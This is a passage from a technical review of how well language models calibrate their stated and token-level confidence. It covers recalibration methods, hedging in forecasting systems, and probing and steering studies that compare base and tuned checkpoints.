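With two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The team used $T = 2.5$, which would turn 95% into about 76%. The same value largely fixed calibration on three different evaluations, as one would expect if tuning had sharpened the model's probabilities by about the same factor everywhere. The team gave a similar explanation, that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could repair.

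Temperature scaling preserves ranking less reliably than Platt scaling. With more than two options, the top option's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on two options, and another has 0.62 on one option and the rest split equally among three. At $T = 2.5$, the top probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.39, so the second question now ranks below the first. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC across questions.

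A single constant may also be too simple for other models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and they developed a method that learns to predict a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. But the method uses features of the text as well as the probability, so it can add information about which answers are right, and its success therefore does not show that the original error was only in the scale.

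The result for token probabilities also does not apply to what models write. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), raising the temperature to its maximum did not stop models from preferring confident phrases to hedged ones. Temperature cannot change a stated number under greedy decoding.

Reasoning before answering can also complicate the comparison between base and tuned models. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) lists this, alongside reinforcement learning, as a threat to the calibration models have after pretraining. If a base model answers at once and a tuned model reasons first, the temperature needed to correct the tuned model may partly reflect the reasoning.

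### How much of the error lies in the scale

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) recalibrated every model they tested in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* to measure how much of its Brier error came from the scale and how much from ranking. Their test has 6,000 biological hypotheses in three fields, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the model sees results from 2 to 16 other experiments and states the probability that a hidden experiment supports it. Half the hypotheses are supported, so always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

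The team fitted Platt scaling on half the hypotheses in each field and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. The team used four of the seven models as released. The other three, called Ibis0, are versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on this task with rewards or losses that favour honest probabilities. The Ibis0 classifier outputs a probability directly instead of writing one as text.

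| Model | Brier score, as given | Brier score, recalibrated | AUROC, as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

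All four released models scored worse than a constant confidence of 50% before recalibration and better than it afterward. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves had slightly different recalibration maps.

Recalibrating Qwen3 and its trained versions shows how much of the gain from training came from better calibration and how much from better ranking. The models rate fixed hypotheses rather than their own answers, so training cannot change what they rate. Without reasoning, training lowered the Brier score by 0.140. Recalibrating both versions reduces the difference to 0.040, so a little over 70% of the gain came from better calibration and the rest from better ranking. With reasoning, recalibration reduces the difference from 0.090 to 0.009, so about 90% of the gain came from better calibration.

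However, "better numbers" do not necessarily mean a better habit of using the scale. The released models' probabilities were too low on average, but low probabilities are often sensible in biology. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, whereas half of the test hypotheses are supported. By Bayes' theorem, raising the starting probability from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, which would turn 0.25 into 0.75. This adds a constant to the log-odds, as Platt's $b$ does. Recalibration therefore makes the same kind of correction whether a model assumed the wrong base rate or habitually writes low numbers.

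The results by field fit a misjudged base rate, or another field-specific cause, better than a fixed habit, which should need a similar correction in each field. Recalibration lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score by 0.114 on drug effects and by about the same amount on genes that cancer cells need, but by only 0.005 on links between genetic variants and traits. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking, so a misjudged base rate is probably not the whole explanation.

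Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration, but practically none of the improvement in resolution, which measures how well it separates true hypotheses from false ones. They acknowledge that the gain in reliability may have carried over because half the hypotheses were true in all three fields.

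A recalibration map fitted on one dataset can fail on another where the model's accuracy is different. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B that Proskurina and colleagues tested had about the same average confidence on ARC-Easy as on MMLU, but its accuracy was 82% on ARC-Easy and 68% on MMLU. If its stated confidence were nearly constant across questions, a map fitted on ARC-Easy would leave it overconfident by about 14 points on MMLU.

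In the biology study, the released Qwen3 still had less than half the classifier's resolution after recalibration. Coarse written numbers may contribute to this gap, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of poorer knowledge. The study also cannot show what preference tuning did, because it includes no base models.

### Forecasts that lean towards 50%

When models forecast events, some researchers report the opposite of saturation. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that searches the news and averages ten forecasts, mostly using OpenAI's o3 model. They found that its forecasts hedged towards 50%, and they corrected this by multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$:

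$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(\sqrt{3}\,\text{logit}(p)\big) = \frac{p^{\sqrt{3}}}{p^{\sqrt{3}} + (1-p)^{\sqrt{3}}}$$

This is Platt scaling with $a = \sqrt{3}$ and $b = 0$. It turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.30 into 0.19, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. The value of $a$ came from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts, so the team did not have to fit it to their own questions.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the constants on the other questions in the test gave 0.1071, and fitting them on a different benchmark gave 0.1104. Isotonic regression did worse, at 0.1097 and 0.1134. The correction increases the error when a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, it lowers a forecast of 0.40 to 0.33, which raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45 if the event happens.

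Alur and colleagues say the hedging probably stems from RLHF, but they did not compare a model before and after tuning, and their own results suggest other explanations. When they applied the correction to the median forecasts of human superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at prediction, the best multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$. RLHF cannot explain hedging in human forecasts. Both sets of forecasts combine several opinions, and averaging can itself produce moderate forecasts. If one run finds decisive evidence and gives 0.9 while another misses it and gives 0.5, the average is 0.7.

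The paper's two examples are not clear cases of hedging either. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, when such indices had risen in about 61% of past months. In the other, it gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would stand from 21 July to 20 August 2024. It lowered its estimate by a point to be safe, but that period included the Paris Olympics.

The same correction made forecasts less accurate in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers. Applied to a GPT-5.1 forecaster on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, it raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, or 1.7%. It also made forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent. The two should sum to 1, and the correction raised the average squared error of their sums by 61%. For example, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.50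 sum to 1.20 before the correction and 1.31 after it.

The model, questions and prompt all differed from those in the earlier study, so the reason for the reversal is uncertain. One plausible cause is that Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts rather than averages. Random variation between runs makes some single forecasts too extreme, and stretching makes them more extreme still. Averaging ten runs without stretching lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. The prompt also warned GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging if it had any effect. Yuan and colleagues gave hedging as their reason for trying the correction, but did not test whether tuning causes hedging.

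Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted Platt scaling instead of fixing the multiplier in advance. The scaling produced no clear overall gain for a forecaster based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary tests showed small gains for one based on Kimi K2.5. The need for correction therefore seems to vary between models, even on similar tasks.

These results suggest that tuning does not give a model one fixed way to convert its estimates into stated probabilities. Correcting inflated confidence in trivia answers means lowering it, but the AIA forecasts improved when probabilities above 50% were raised. Tuning could cause both patterns only if its effect on stated probabilities depends on the task.

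## Comparing the stated number with signals inside the model

Recalibration uses only the number a model writes. With an open model, researchers can also look for the step where the spread disappears in the computation that produces that number.

### Averaging over the numbers a model nearly wrote

The last step, picking one number from the next-token probabilities, is the easiest to undo. Suppose a model puts 60% on "95" and 40% on "80" for one question, and 95% on "95" and 5% on "80" for another. Greedy decoding writes 95 both times, but the average weighted by probability is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 for the first question and about 94 for the second.

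The digit-by-digit formula from Merdjanovska and colleagues approximates this average for models that write one digit per token. It is approximate because an interface usually gives probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model actually wrote. In the first example, the tens digit contributes 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86, and the units digit after a 9 is always 5, so the formula gives 86 + 5 = 91 instead of 89.

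A reply of 100 causes a bigger error, because the printed formula counts its first digit, 1, as ten points. If a model gave 95 a probability of 70% and 100 a probability of 30%, and then wrote 95, the formula would give 71, although the true average is 96.5. This hardly matters for Qwen3-32B on film reviews, where its highest reply was 98, but it would seriously distort the results for a model that often writes 100. Some models have a single token for each whole number, which avoids both problems. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training stated confidence, converts the scores of the tokens for 0 to 100 into probabilities that sum to 1.

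On four classification datasets, weighting the digits raised the average area under the accuracy–rejection curve from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four sampled replies did about as well (0.734) but took four times the compute. The weighted values also provided finer thresholds. Reaching 98% accuracy on SST-2 meant rejecting 28.1% of answers with the weighted values, compared with 39.7% with the written numbers.

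Little of this gain is new information about which answers are right, as the small rise in AUROC suggested. ECE barely changed either (0.235 to 0.234), and part of the gain in area probably comes from having fewer ties. If Qwen3-32B has a much better estimate of its accuracy, that estimate does not reach the probabilities it assigns to the digits.

### Probes and steering

At every token, each layer of a language model updates a list of several thousand numbers, the *hidden state*. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state $h$,

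$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

that a researcher fits to predict something, such as whether the answer is right. The weights $w$ define a direction, and states further along it get higher predictions. Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged.

*Steering* alters the computation itself. The researcher averages the hidden states from high-confidence cases, subtracts the average from low-confidence cases, and adds a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model is running:

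$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

For example, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 25 questions of each kind and scaled the difference to 3% of the typical size of the hidden state. Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when they added the scaled difference and more when they subtracted it.

Unlike a probe, steering can show that the output depends on a direction in the model's activations. But it needs a comparison, because steering along an arbitrary direction can also change stated confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct along the direction under study and 20 random directions. The effects on calibration were small and appeared mainly in stated confidence, and the direction under study did not consistently outperform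 the random ones.

### From the answer to the number

A model could wait until the prompt reaches "Confidence:" and then work out its confidence from the question and answer, or it could form an estimate while finishing the answer and look it up later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for the second explanation, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA.

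Steering the hidden state at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence, while steering one token later had no effect. The line break mattered most in layers 21 to 25, and the colon after "Confidence" mattered most in layers 30 to 35. Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence cases had no such effect.

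To trace how information reached the colon, the researchers stopped the colon from drawing on earlier parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than a control did. With a short prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, blocking the line break changed up to 21%. It had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens between the line break and the colon.

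Gemma used both ends of the scale in these tests and had an AUROC of 0.71, so the tests show how a model produces a fairly informative rating, but not how the spread gets lost. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two smaller models with a more serious problem. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

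The team measured a model's preference for high numbers as the average raw score of tokens that begin numbers from 70 to 99, minus the average for numbers from 0 to 30. They took wrong answers with high confidence ratings, replaced them with the right answers, and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the preference. They then traced which connections in the network carried the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections reproduced over 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets.

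This fits Kumaran and colleagues' account quite well. The interventions on individual components acted only at the last position before the number, so they would affect how the model reads out an estimate rather than how it first forms one.

Steering against the components lowered ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Platt scaling, which only relabels the written numbers, reached 0.008 for Llama. Replacing the components' outputs with an average gave Llama a lower ECE than milder steering did (0.018 versus 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 versus 0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the ratings produced by averaging were almost certainly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The components seem to push ratings up in general. This fits a habit in how the models use the scale, although the components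 could instead be inflating an estimate.

### What the internal signal tracks

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing Qwen's wrong answers with other text. The table shows the average change in the preference for high numbers. Its examples are for a question about one man's occupation, which the model had answered with "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
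| Same meaning as the right answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about as much for a right answer as for nonsense. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model gave and are largely insensitive to whether it is correct. But they had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The network as a whole may therefore be more sensitive to correctness than the components they studied.

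*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models have good information about their accuracy but don't use it when stating confidence. Unusually, much of its evidence comes from base models. In the base Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem ($R^2$ = 0.55) and another predicted its stated confidence ($R^2$ = 0.85). The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

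Perpendicular directions are limited evidence of separate signals, because two probes can be perpendicular and still make the same predictions. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, but their predictions match. Miao and Ungar ran further tests on groups of ten directions to address this problem.

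The relationship also depended on the method. When they built the directions by subtracting averages, the cosine reached +0.26 if the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 if it asked for confidence and a solution. They attribute this reversal to the model's reasoning. But the printed prompt asks for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the request is therefore a more likely cause.

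The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The probe supplies the estimate, and steering makes the model write it. The result shows that the hidden state contains useful information, but not that the model would have used it without steering.

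Other evidence suggests that stated confidence leaves information out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mostly measures something else, namely how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The study covers eight tuned models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The test compares how well the same rating predicts two outcomes:

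$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The average gap was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, but only +0.015 for token-probability confidence in the non-reasoning models. A gap could arise simply because the model bases its decision on the rating or on whatever produced it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

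Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Using the hidden state just after the answer, they predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for the two predictions were nearly perpendicular. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

A simpler explanation fits these findings about as well. Suppose the model has one partly wrong estimate of its chance of being right, and uses it both to state its confidence and to decide whether to abstain. Errors in the estimate would then affect both, so the stated confidence would predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. A sincerely mistaken person would likewise state 95% confidence and then bet on the answer. The two probe scores are also hard to compare, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness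 depends on facts it may not have learned.

In the study, Gemma 4 rated its confidence in its MMLU-Pro answers at 100 more than 98% of the time when asked for a number. When asked to choose among ten labelled levels of confidence, it gave ratings that varied enough to help predict abstention. The written number therefore left out a good deal of variation, though this variation was mostly related to whether the model later abstained rather than to whether its answer was correct.

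The studies disagree most about what this extra variation means. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. They interpret the difference as a richer evaluation of the answer. But that hidden state helps produce the rating, so it should predict the rating well whether or not the extra variation reflects the answer's quality. Token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 vs. 0.71). Kumaran later found that the extra variation carries almost no information about correctness, which also counts against this interpretation.

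Studies also disagree about how much a model's hidden state indicates about its accuracy. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe did no better than a combination of stated confidence and token probabilities, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover. Miao and Ungar's result may differ because of the tasks. Their accuracy probe uses the state before the model answers a maths problem, and the difficulty of such a problem is often apparent from the problem itself. For the obscure facts in Kumaran's test, a probe at the end of the question had an AUROC of only 0.53.

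### What survives tuning

Miao and Ungar took steering directions from base models and applied them to the tuned versions. The table shows the tuned models' average stated confidence.

| Tuned model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

A direction that controls stated confidence before tuning therefore still controls it afterwards. This is compatible with tuning having kept the mechanism for raising and lowering the number but left it at a higher setting. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may still have the underlying signal but fail to express it in the stated number. Their test does not show that information about accuracy survived, because they transferred the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy.

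The study reports two different averages for the base Llama's confidence on MMLU without steering, 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another, so it is also hard to say how far tuning moved the setting.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, looked for surviving information in token probabilities, which are often better calibrated in base models. Their simplest method gives the tuned model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to its tokens. To avoid running a second model, they also trained a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden state to the base model's state for the same text:

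$$\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = W h_{\text{tuned}} + b$$

The base model's output layer then turns $\hat{h}_{\text{base}}$ into token probabilities. The tuned model still writes the answer. Training the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

Tan and colleagues tested three tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Compared with the best alternative methods that don't require correct answers, running the base model cut ECE by 42.9% on average, and the linear map cut it by 35.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 with the base model and 0.039 with the map. They conclude that tuning does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration.

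Much of the improvement could come from lowering probabilities that were too high. On the four sets of open questions, a single temperature fitted to correct answers gave a better Brier score than the map in all 12 comparisons. On MMLU, however, the map and the temperature gave Llama almost the same ECE (0.034 and 0.031), but the map had a much better Brier score (0.150 compared with 0.202), so it must have separated right from wrong answers better. The map also worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on, while the fitted temperature did much worse.

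These results show that the tuned model's hidden state contains enough information to approximate the base model's probabilities. This is not very surprising, because the state represents the same question and answer, and the map learns from the base model how to turn them into probabilities. The results do not show that the tuned model uses this information when it writes "95".

Confidence from the base model is not always more reliable either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared it with agreement among repeated answers on the outputs of five Qwen3 models. Base-model confidence did worse for every model and dataset.

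BaseCal includes stated confidence among its comparison methods, so it is one of the few studies with stage-by-stage results for stated confidence. The table gives ECE on TriviaQA for three checkpoints of Olmo2-7B, an open model.

| Checkpoint | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.058 |
| After DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.027 |
| Final model | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.031 |

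During DPO, token probabilities became less well calibrated while stated confidence became better calibrated. Changes in accuracy may partly explain this, and ECE does not measure spread. But Proskurina and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing base and chat models, so BaseCal's success with token probabilities is not enough to determine how stated confidence changed.

### Running the same tests on both checkpoints

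A probe can find information that a model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the hidden state at positions where steering had no effect on the reply. A successful probe on a tuned model therefore does not by itself show that tuning blocked a signal that previously affected the stated number, because the base model may not have used that signal either.

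Most of these studies examined only tuned models, and Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints. For a direct test, a researcher would give the same questions, answers to rate and request for confidence to an SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model trained from it. The researcher would then fit a correctness probe to each checkpoint and compare the probe's AUROC with that of the stated numbers.

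| Probe's AUROC after tuning | Stated confidence after tuning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Lower AUROC | The information survives, but less of it reaches the number |
| Lower | Lower AUROC | Tuning damaged the information itself |
| Unchanged | Same AUROC, higher numbers | Tuning mainly changed the level of the ratings |

Adding the base model would extend the test to SFT, though missing replies and different prompt formats would complicate the comparison. The researcher should also steer each checkpoint along its accuracy direction and, for comparison, along random directions. If steering along the accuracy direction changed the stated number before preference tuning but not after, tuning would have weakened a link between that direction and the number that the model had used.
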